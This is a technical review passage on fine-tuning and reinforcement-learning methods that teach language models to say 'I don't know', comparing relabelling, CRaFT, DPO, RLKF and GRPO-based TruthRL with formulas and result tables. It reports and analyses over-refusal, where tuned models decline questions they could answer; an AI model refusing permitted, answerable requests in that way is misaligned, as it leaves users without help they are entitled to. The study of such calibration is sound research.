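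In a second experiment, on TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues trained one model on the reference answers alone, another with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and a third with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned to questions at random. As questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second declined more often. The third declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Teaching a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge therefore requires putting the "I don't know" labels on questions it doesn't know, since simply showing it many refusals teaches it to refuse indiscriminately.

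On this account, replacement teaches the model to fall back on a refusal. Padding teaches it to give a plausible guess with "I am unsure" attached, so the system still produces the hallucination and depends on the cut-off to withhold it.

More recent evidence on the importance of the target text comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They searched ordinary fine-tuning data for the examples that most affect abstention, using influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The score of an example $z$ is

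$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z),$$

where $f$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to abstaining responses on 300 unanswerable questions, $\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A high score means that more weight on $z$ should make abstention more likely. One example with a very low score asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compares them.

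The researchers changed the 2.5 per cent of the data at either end of the ranking in different ways and retrained four models of one to seven billion parameters. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had small, erratic effects, some of them opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the examples' responses as abstentions consistently raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined, and rewriting them to encourage answering lowered it. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting the same number of random examples. In some models, however, the gain from rewriting high-scoring examples was large early in training and then faded.

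Relabelling an unknown question gives the model an example of declining to answer, which deleting the question does not. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that deleting unknown questions prevents the damage caused by learning them, since preventing that damage does not itself teach a model to decline. Luo and colleagues found that changing a small number of targets can shift a model's behaviour. But they studied questions that nobody can answer, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world, so their results do not show that the model learns where its own knowledge ends.

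### Why tuned models decline too much

Replacement tuning often makes a model decline questions it could answer, though how often depends on the model used for comparison. Of every hundred ParaRel questions, the LLaMA-13B model tuned by replacement declined 56. The original pretrained model would have got about 7 of those 56 right. The ordinarily tuned model would have got at least 22 right, since it answered 67 questions correctly and the replacement model attempted only 44. Most of the lost correct answers are therefore to questions the model could have learned to answer during the same training.

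Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, attribute over-abstention to two conflicts in the training data. The first, static conflict, occurs when two questions have nearly the same internal representation in the model but get opposite labels. For example, a model may guess one minor footballer's birthplace correctly and miss another's. Training then pushes it to answer the first question and decline the second, but because it represents them so similarly, it may learn to decline both. To measure static conflict, the researchers compared the network's last-layer representations of the questions. They counted a conflict when a question labelled "I don't know" had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the most similar question labelled with an answer. Plain relabelling produced many such pairs across models and datasets.

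Dynamic conflict comes from labels that go out of date as the model learns to answer more questions during tuning. To find the affected questions, Zhu and colleagues ran what they call rehearsal training. They briefly fine-tuned the model on the questions it knew best and then retested it on the whole training set. On MMLU, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct improved on 69 per cent of the questions for which its correctness had been below one half.

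That figure overstates the problem. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability of the right option, and any rise counts as an improvement, so a question that moves from 0.10 to 0.12 counts even though it is still unknown. TriviaQA instead uses the share of ten sampled answers that are correct, and the comparable figure there was 12 per cent after most of the rehearsal runs and 23 per cent after the longest. Dynamic conflict probably matters less for open questions than for multiple-choice ones.

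Their repair, CRaFT, filters the training data before the real tuning begins:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity among ten sampled responses.
2. Run the rehearsal and measure again.
3. Discard the unknown questions on which correctness did not fall during the rehearsal, because the model may be about to learn them.
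4. From the rest, keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest, and change the targets of the latter to "I don't know".

Zhu and colleagues justify using certainty by arguing that correctness can jump when the internal representation changes slightly, whereas certainty changes smoothly. This argument is weak because the probability of the right answer also changes smoothly with the representation. The filter probably works because it removes the middle of the range, where similar questions get opposite labels. However, choosing the least certain unknown questions leaves out those the model gets confidently wrong, so the model gets little practice at declining them.

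The table gives the right and wrong answers per hundred in-domain questions, with the remainder declined (or, rarely, not readable as an answer).

| Model and dataset | Before tuning | Plain relabelling | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, MMLU | 45.6 right, 52.8 wrong | 44.5 right, 39.6 wrong | 43.9 right, 36.4 wrong |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 54.0 right, 46.0 wrong | 41.3 right, 18.3 wrong | 38.5 right, 12.9 wrong |
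| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 66.8 right, 33.1 wrong | 63.9 right, 21.6 wrong | 53.3 right, 9.6 wrong |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 66.8 right, 33.2 wrong | 45.4 right, 13.2 wrong | 43.5 right, 10.9 wrong |

For a method meant to reduce over-abstention, this is an odd result. In all four rows, CRaFT leaves the model with fewer correct answers than plain relabelling does, and with more refusals. Counting two further datasets from outside the training data, it gives fewer correct answers in seven of eight comparisons. The improvement that Zhu and colleagues report is in their own measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it geometrically, but it simplifies to

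$$\text{THS} = c - \frac{c_0}{w_0}\,w,$$

where $c$ and $w$ are the shares of right and wrong answers after tuning, and $c_0$ and $w_0$ are the shares before. This is the usual scoring with an error penalty of λ = $c_0/w_0$, which gives zero to the initial model and also to one that declines at random. For LLaMA3 on MMLU, the penalty is about 2, and CRaFT scores 34.0 against 20.4 for plain relabelling. With a penalty below about 0.9, plain relabelling would win.

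The filter improves the choice of which questions to decline. On the same test, CRaFT answered 63 of every 100 questions, 53 correctly and 10 incorrectly. If the plainly relabelled model had declined at random until it reached the same coverage, it would have answered 47 correctly and 16 incorrectly. Still, on TriviaQA with λ = 1, the untuned LLaMA3 model scores 33.6, slightly more than either tuned version. This may be partly because both tuned versions trained on four "I don't know" targets for every answered question.

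Plain relabelling remains a common baseline, though its label noise is still a concern. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that known and unknown questions overlap heavily in the internal representations of newer models. It improved on plain relabelling by training on only the quarter of the questions furthest from a probe's boundary between the two groups.

### Targets that carry a degree of confidence

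Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to make training targets reflect how well a model knows an answer, which a yes-or-no label leaves out, in *Alignment for Honesty*. They sampled ten responses from LLaMA2-Chat-13B to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions. Their simplest method, Absolute, uses a correct response as the target if at least one of the ten was right and a refusal otherwise. The Confidence methods use the same labels but begin each known answer with a statement such as "I'm about 90% confident", in numbers or in words. Multisample makes ten training examples from each question, one per response, and replaces only the wrong responses with refusals.

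They scored the tuned models against the original one. The prudence score is the percentage of questions that the tuned model declined, out of those that neither model answered correctly. The over-conservativeness score is the percentage that the tuned model declined, out of those that the original model answered correctly. The honesty score averages prudence with 100 minus over-conservativeness, so a model that always declines and one that never declines both score 50. Accuracy counts any response that contains the right answer, even if it also expresses doubt.

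| Training targets | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Reference answers for unknown questions | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence, in numbers | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Even with Absolute's generous labelling rule, the tuned model declined a tenth of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, so strict labels are not the only cause of over-abstention. Adding a statement of confidence to the known answers raised prudence by 11 to 13 points, although the refusals in the training data stayed the same. Learning how well it knows the answers to known questions seems to help the model recognise unknown ones.

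Results from Yang and colleagues also support the finding about new facts. They had the model generate 1,000 questions that it was likely to know, and it answered them all correctly before tuning. After tuning with reference answers for the unknown questions, it got 87.7 per cent right, while all the models trained with refusals stayed near 96 per cent. Training for abstention also reduced performance on other tasks only slightly. On requests such as summarising and creative writing, GPT-4 rated the original model's responses 8.62 out of 10, against 8.61 for Confidence in words and 8.56 for Multisample.

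Multisample's higher refusal rate probably follows from its loss. If the model gets a question right seven times out of ten, the training data contain seven correct responses and three refusals, and the loss is lowest when the model refuses with a probability of 30 per cent. Yang and colleagues tested at temperature zero, where the model picks the most likely continuation, so it would answer this question and refuse one that it gets right only three times out of ten. The effective threshold is then about one half, which is right for λ = 1, whereas Absolute's labels put it at one tenth. At a temperature of 1, the model would sometimes refuse the first question and sometimes answer the second.

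## Preference optimization that ranks "I don't know" above wrong answers

In supervised tuning, each question comes with one target response. If the target is an answer, training raises the probability of that answer, and the probability of "I don't know" falls only because the probabilities must add up to one. Preference optimization uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it can directly lower the probability of refusals on questions the model should answer and of invented answers on questions it should decline.

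### Building the pairs

Cheng and colleagues sample the responses from their warm-up model, the one they fine-tuned on half of the labelled questions, and pair them according to the question's label:

- On a known question, the chosen response is a correct answer that the model generated, and the rejected response is the refusal.
- On an unknown question, the chosen response is the refusal, and the rejected response is a wrong answer that the model generated.

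The refusal is always the same sentence, which begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". Suppose a model always names Canberra as the capital of Australia but makes up a name when asked who designed a minor footbridge. "Canberra" then ranks above the refusal for the first question, and the refusal ranks above the made-up name for the second.

### The loss and one worked pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise a reward $r$ minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from a reference model. The best possible model under that objective has a closed form:

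$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that a model gives response $y$ to a particular question, $r(y)$ is the reward for that response, and $Z$ is a constant for the question that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\,[\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)] + \beta \log Z$. The last term is the same for both responses to a question, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Substituting the rewards gives a loss that depends on how far training has moved each response. Let $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss for one pair is then

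$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $g$ is positive for a response that has become more likely than it was under the reference model. Cheng and colleagues use the warm-up model as the reference.

Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same weight on both pushes. The weight starts at one half. It rises toward 1 as the rejected response becomes more likely relative to the chosen one, and falls toward 0 as the reverse happens. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

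The following log-probabilities are invented. On an unknown question, the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −3.0 (5 per cent) and one wrong answer −2.0 (13.5 per cent). With β = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the loss at the start and at two possible later points is:

| | Refusal (chosen) | Wrong answer (rejected) | Gain of refusal over wrong answer | Loss | Weight |
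|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Later, case A | −0.5 | −5.0 | 2.5 + 3.0 = 5.5 | 0.455 | 0.37 |
| Later, case B | −4.0 | −8.5 | −1.0 + 6.5 = 5.5 | 0.455 | 0.37 |

In case A, training has worked as intended, and the refusal now has a probability of 61 per cent and the wrong answer less than 1 per cent. In case B, the probability of the wrong answer has fallen almost to zero, but that of the refusal has also dropped, to 1.8 per cent. The rest has gone to other text, such as another wrong answer or a differently worded refusal. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses have changed relative to each other. Every update is meant to raise the probability of the refusal, but all responses share the same parameters, so lowering the probability of one can also lower that of others.

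This is probably what went wrong when Cheng and colleagues used the DPO loss alone and the model sometimes failed to reproduce its refusal sentence. They repaired it by adding the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The supervised loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so it differs between the two cases. If the refusal is 20 tokens long, the loss is 0.025 in case A and 0.2 in case B. With the ten-out-of-ten labels, α = 0.01 worked best, and larger values did one to two points worse.

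At α = 0.01, the supervised term pulls on the refusal only about a hundredth as hard as the DPO loss does at the start of the example. That is probably too weak to have much effect on which questions the model declines. It more likely restored the wording that the automatic scoring searches for.

### Scoring with a separate reward model

Cheng and colleagues also tried the older approach of training a second network, the reward model, to score responses. They initialised it from the warm-up model and trained it on pairs built in the same way. The loss, $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, is low when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

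One way to use the reward model is best-of-ten sampling. The warm-up model writes ten responses to a question at a temperature of 1.0, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The language model needs no further training, but the system has to generate and score ten responses for every question.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead uses the scores to train the language model. The model generates responses to the training questions, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, predicts their scores. Training makes a response more likely if it scored above the prediction and less likely if it scored below. PPO also clips the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, which limits how far one update can move the model. PPO needs no extra computation after training, but Cheng and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train with it,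 compared with 8 for DPO.

### Results on TriviaQA

By the ten-out-of-ten rule, Llama-2-7b-chat knew 45.05 per cent of the test questions. The table gives percentages of all test questions.

| Method | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to say "I don't know" | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 |
| Supervised tuning | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 |
| DPO with supervised term | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 |
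| Best-of-ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 |

All three preference methods beat supervised tuning on the truthful rate, but by only two to four points. The more important difference is in the mix of outcomes. DPO gives almost 11 more correct answers per hundred questions than supervised tuning, and almost 8 fewer correct refusals. Against prompting, it gives slightly more correct answers and 9 more correct refusals. Best-of-ten leads DPO by one point, or about 120 questions, at ten times the generation cost. (On Natural Questions, outside the training data, supervised tuning kept a higher truthful rate than any of the three.)

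The column of correct answers includes right answers to questions labeled "unknown", so it slightly overstates how many known questions a model still answers. For example, Cheng and colleagues report that the model trained with supervised tuning declined 19.24 per cent of all questions despite their "known" label. Since 45 of every hundred questions were labeled "known", it answered at most 25.8 of those. At least 2.8 of its 28.6 correct answers were therefore to questions that, by their label, it should have declined.

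The truthful rate also doesn't show how many answers were wrong. By subtraction, the DPO model attempted 16.4 unknown questions per hundred questions, and the supervised model attempted 8.8. The supervised model gave 6 wrong answers per hundred, about two thirds of the number of unknown questions it attempted. If the same ratio held for DPO, the DPO model gave about 11 wrong answers per hundred. It also declined about 11 known questions, while the supervised model declined 19. On this rough estimate, DPO gained about two correct answers for each extra wrong one, so it scores better than the supervised model if the error penalty λ is below about 2.

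The table leaves out the warm-up model, which trained on only half the data. Some of the difference between supervised tuning and DPO may therefore come from the smaller training set rather than from the preferences.

### Why preferences recover known answers

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to preference optimization encouraging the model to answer. The two losses suggest how. After supervised tuning, the refusal has an advantage when the model must pick a single response, because its wording is always the same while the answers vary. Suppose the model gives 40 per cent of its probability to the refusal and 30 per cent to each of two names. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so it produces the refusal, even though the model gives 60 per cent of its probability to answering. Cheng and colleagues used greedy decoding in every test except best-of-ten.

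DPO instead compares the refusal with one particular answer. Consider a group of questions that the network cannot tell apart. In a share $q$ of the pairs, an answer beats the refusal, and in the rest the refusal beats an answer. Assume also that the network can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and let $m$ be β times the change in the log-odds of answering over refusing. The average loss is

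$$-q \log \sigma(m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = q$. The log-odds of answering then change by

$$\frac{m}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $q$ = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the change is about 4.1, which multiplies the odds of answering by 58. In the example above, the odds of the name against the refusal would rise from 30:40 to more than 40:1. With $q$ = 0.4, the odds are divided by 58 instead. Training to this optimum would act almost like a switch, turning answers on in groups where most pairs favour answering. Cheng and colleagues' single pass through the data at a low learning rate will stop well short of the optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

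The selection of pairs may have the same effect. A question that the warm-up model declines in every sample can't form a pair, because there is no wrong answer to reject if the question is unknown and no correct answer to choose if it is known. The supervised model in the table declined 84 per cent of unknown questions but only 43 per cent of known ones. If the warm-up model behaved similarly, more unknown questions than known ones would drop out, and the remaining pairs would favour answering. This is a conjecture, because Cheng and colleagues do not report how many pairs of each kind they used.

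### No pair ranks a correct answer above a wrong one

The pairs imply that a correct answer is better than a refusal, and a refusal is better than a wrong answer, but no pair directly compares a correct answer with a wrong one. The model learns to prefer an answer to a refusal on known questions and a refusal to an answer on unknown ones. A reward model could rank every pair correctly by judging only whether the question looks familiar, ignoring which answer the response gives.

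In best-of-ten sampling, the ten responses to a familiar question might include three different names. The reward model then has to choose among them, but its training never included such a comparison. It is therefore not surprising that this method produced slightly fewer correct answers than DPO's single response.

The strict rule does the most harm on questions that the model sometimes gets right. If the model answers a question correctly seven times out of ten, the rule labels it unknown. The training pair then ranks a refusal above one of the three wrong answers, and the seven correct answers do not appear in any pair. Ranking a correct answer above a wrong one could teach the model to answer correctly more consistently.

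### Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, add the missing comparison. Their method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), samples $N$ responses to a question, counts the correct ones, $N_c$, and builds one pair:

$$\text{pair} = \begin{cases} \text{correct} \succ \text{refusal} & \text{if } N_c = N,\\ \text{correct} \succ \text{wrong} & \text{if } 1 \le N_c < N,\\ \text{refusal} \succ \text{wrong} & \text{if } N_c = 0. \end{cases}$$

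A refusal is now preferred only if the model never got the question right, which is much more lenient than requiring ten correct answers out of ten. For questions the model gets right only some of the time, no preference pair includes a refusal, so the reward model must generalize from the two extremes to compare a refusal with an answer.

For questions without reference answers, Xu and colleagues rank answering above refusing if more than half of the sampled responses give the same answer, and refusing above answering if fewer do. As with the entropy labels, a repeated mistake counts as knowledge under this method. It also can't produce pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, because the answers haven't been checked.

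The training then has two stages:

1. Train a reward model on general human preference data about helpfulness, then on the new pairs.
2. Optimise Llama-2-7b-chat against this reward model with PPO, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The method was tested on synthetic arithmetic, GSM8K school math problems (training used only the questions), and TriviaQA. The table shows right and wrong answers per hundred questions, and the rest are refusals.

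| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 36.1 right, 59.4 wrong | 24.6 right, 73.8 wrong | 58.9 right, 38.8 wrong |
| Cautious system prompt | 24.1 right, 31.0 wrong | 10.4 right, 35.7 wrong | 42.4 right, 36.3 wrong |
| PPO, helpfulness reward only | 27.4 right, 40.9 wrong | 17.4 right, 57.1 wrong | 51.7 right, 36.7 wrong |
| PPO, fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 27.6 right, 32.4 wrong | 8.6 right, 40.4 wrong | – |
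| Supervised tuning | 52.4 right, 37.8 wrong | 4.7 right, 15.5 wrong | – |
| RLKF | 31.9 right, 11.9 wrong | 17.0 right, 40.4 wrong | 50.1 right, 18.1 wrong |

On arithmetic, the RLKF model gave 88 per cent as many correct answers as the baseline with no system prompt, and 80 per cent fewer wrong ones. It declined less often on addition, subtraction and short numbers, and more often on multiplication and division. The operation and the number of digits are visible in the question, so it is easier to learn when to decline here than on factual questions, where the model has to tell which facts it remembers. On TriviaQA, where difficulty is harder to see, the model still avoided about 21 wrong answers while losing only about 9 correct ones.

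RLKF's result on GSM8K is much less impressive. It answered 57 of every 100 problems, 17 correctly and 40 incorrectly. If the model without a system prompt had declined at random until it answered the same share, it would have done almost as well, with about 14 right answers and 43 wrong ones.

Supervised tuning did better than Xu and colleagues' discussion suggests. It gave far more correct arithmetic answers than any other method, presumably because the correct answers in its training data also improved the model's arithmetic. It also beat RLKF on arithmetic by 61.2 to 56.5 on their combined measure, and RLKF comes out ahead on arithmetic only if λ is above about 0.8. Xu and colleagues stress instead that supervised tuning declined 80 per cent of GSM8K problems, which they call overfitting.

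They also tested the reward model directly on new pairs. After training only on helpfulness, it ranked a correct arithmetic answer above a wrong one 55.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the arithmetic pairs raised this to 78.5 per cent. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 73.0 per cent for the helpfulness model to 69.1 per cent for the final reward model, which was trained on both kinds of new pair. The arithmetic gain shows that a reward model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, at least when its training pairs include that comparison. None of the comparisons isolates how much these pairs contributed to RLKF's results.

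Xu and colleagues (RLKF) and Cheng and colleagues (DPO) both tested Llama-2-7b-chat on the same TriviaQA questions. Per hundred questions, the RLKF model gave 50 correct and 18 wrong answers, and the DPO model gave 39 correct and an estimated 11 wrong. The two teams used different prompts and scoring, but the DPO model would be expected to answer fewer questions, because Cheng and colleagues taught it to refuse if it had failed even once in ten tries. Xu and colleagues taught theirs to refuse only if it had failed every time.

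### Newer uses of the same pairs

The DPO loss does not itself link refusing to not knowing. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, used DPO to make models refuse questions about a harmless topic, such as rivers. In their 960 preference pairs, the preferred response is a refusal on the chosen topic and an ordinary response elsewhere, regardless of what the model knows. What the model learns to refuse depends on the pairs, and recent work has adapted them to other kinds of missing information.

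*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) applies DPO to models that call external tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. The chosen response is an honest abstention if the necessary tool is missing, and a correct use of the tool if it is available. Because the researchers control which tools the model has, they can label responses without estimating what it knows.

*Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a small model instructed to refuse when the supplied legal text was insufficient often refused even when the text contained the answer. Without the instruction, the model almost always answered those questions, so it was able to find the information. The paper proposes training on preference pairs that favor an answer when the text is sufficient and a refusal when it isn't. The researchers hypothesize that this will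 reduce unnecessary refusals and increase justified ones, which a prompt alone could not do.

After supervised refusal tuning, models that take images as well as text also decline questions they could have answered. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference optimization to move the boundary between answering and refusing, so that the model declines fewer of these questions.

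*DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about photographs, many from cameras mounted on glasses, in a contest that deducted points for wrong answers. The team trained it to refuse with supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and combined the answers of several tuned versions. The system came first in one task and second in the other two, but it also had elaborate search components, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well DPO itself works.

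Their account of grading is more useful. The contest's grader was not available for training, so they built a substitute from a language model and found that the scores depended heavily on the choice of model and prompt. The version that best matched the official scores was much stricter than a human and marked many acceptable answers wrong. If such a grader labels the responses, some pairs will rank "I don't know" above a correct answer, and DPO will lower the probability of that answer just as it would for a made-up one.

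## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Unlike preference methods, reinforcement learning can work without anyone deciding before training which questions the model knows the answers to. The model responds to each training question several times, a grader scores the responses, and the update favours whichever scored best, whether that was an answer or "I don't know".

### One round of training

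Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. Where PPO compares a response's score with a critic's prediction, GRPO compares it with the average of the group. One round has four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of responses to one question, often eight, under a prompt that allows it to say "I don't know".
2. A grader marks each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. The usual ternary reward gives these 1, −1 and 0.
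3. The algorithm computes each response's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the group as a whole.
4. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. As in PPO, clipping limits how far one update can go.

The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

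where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ is the size of the group. Suppose a group of four contains one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. Under the ternary reward the average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. If the grader instead gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87.

| Response | Ternary reward | Advantage | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage |
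|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.73 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | +0.30 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |

With the ternary reward, the abstention scores above the average, so the model becomes more likely to decline this question. The right-or-wrong reward treats the abstention as an error. Many graders give 0 rather than −1 for an error, but the advantages are the same because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

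The ternary reward does not favour abstaining everywhere. If a group has $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers and a wrong answer costs λ, the average reward is $(c - \lambda w)/G$. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when $\lambda w > c$, which is the same as

$$\frac{c}{c+w} < \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, and the left-hand side is a noisy estimate of the model's success rate on this question, based on a few attempts. If the model gets a question right 60 per cent of the time and a group contains one abstention and seven attempts, wrong answers will outnumber correct ones in about 29 per cent of groups. With λ = 1, those groups push the model to decline a question that it should answer. Over many groups, the pushes in the right direction outweigh them.

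### Why a right-or-wrong reward removes abstention

Under a right-or-wrong reward, an abstention never has a positive advantage. If the group contains a correct answer, the abstention's reward is below the average. If it doesn't, every response has the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A wrong answer has the same advantage as an abstention, but reinforcing correct answers also reinforces the general tendency to answer, which produces the wrong ones too. In the example, the three answers have a combined advantage of +0.58 and the abstention has −0.58, so the update favors answering even though two of the three answers were wrong.

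In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Before and after training, they gave the models questions that nobody can answer: 600 word problems with missing or contradictory information, 246 altered competition problems, and 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

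Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 per cent of the word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. Across the four models and three sets of questions, nine of the twelve refusal rates after training were 2 per cent or less, and the highest was 16 per cent. These rates had little room to fall, since the models' averages before training were between 0 and 20 per cent. But testing the same model before and after training gives a cleaner comparison than testing separately built reasoning and non-reasoning models. The tendency not to refuse may also spread beyond the training subject. Ravikumar cites work by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to try to use tools they did not have, although the training involved no tools.

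Song and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary number, and gave the models a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1 to 73 per cent on the altered competition problems and from 1 to 94 per cent on the factual questions. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly changed on the mathematics until 30 per cent of the training problems were unsolvable. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five points or less, but by up to ten on a set of only 40 problems. The researchers checked 300 samples and found that about 13 per cent of o3-mini's alterations had not worked as intended.

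Unlike the ternary reward, this one gives nothing for declining a solvable problem, even if the model has no hope of solving it. Suppose a model thinks a problem is unsolvable with probability $u$, and that it would answer correctly with probability $p$ if a solution exists. The expected reward is $u$ for declining and $(1-u)p$ for answering. If the model can't tell the altered problems from the originals and they make up 10 per cent of the data, declining earns more only when $p$ is below about 0.11. If they make up half, declining earns more for every problem the model might get wrong. This is consistent with the result at the 50 per cent mix, where Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55 to 45 per cent. The training mainly teaches a model to notice missing information in a question, which is different from noticing that it lacks a fact.

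### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the ternary reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that have answers. The method first appeared in September 2025. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. The researchers tested the models on CRAG and on three datasets not used in training: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Questions in the last two require combining several facts. They ran every experiment both with and without retrieved documents in the prompt, and used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to judge the answers against reference answers.

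The table gives results per hundred questions for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with web pages. Wei and colleagues report right and wrong answers, and the rest are abstentions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary supervised tuning | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| RLKF | 49.5 | 30.6 | 19.9 |
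| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, ternary reward (TruthRL) | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The two GRPO rows differ only in the reward. The ternary model gave about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher unless the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a fifth of the credit for a right one. It also chose which questions to decline better than chance would. If the right-or-wrong model had declined at random until it answered 76 questions, it would have had about 46 right and 30 wrong, while the ternary model had 57 right and 19 wrong. Without web pages, the ternary model gave 39 right and 16 wrong answers and declined 45 questions, while the right-or-wrong model gave 43 right and 57 wrong and declined none.

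Wei and colleagues also plotted the share of abstentions during training. Under the right-or-wrong reward, it quickly dropped almost to zero. Under the ternary reward, it stayed substantial. Abstention became steadily more common in groups of responses that contained only abstentions and wrong answers, and rarer in groups with at least one correct answer. They call the groups with a correct answer "anti-abstention" groups, which is a little too simple. The group of four in the example above contains a correct answer but still makes abstention more likely, because the wrong answers outnumber the correct one.

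TruthRL's gains were uneven. On MuSiQue, where the models rarely found the right answer, its score (right answers minus wrong ones) was slightly negative in all four combinations of model and setting, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. With Qwen and no retrieval, refusal-aware tuning narrowly beat TruthRL on two of the four test sets. Larger models gained less on CRAG, where the score rose by 32 points for the 8B Llama model, 11 for a 32B Qwen model and 8.5 for Llama-3.3-70B.

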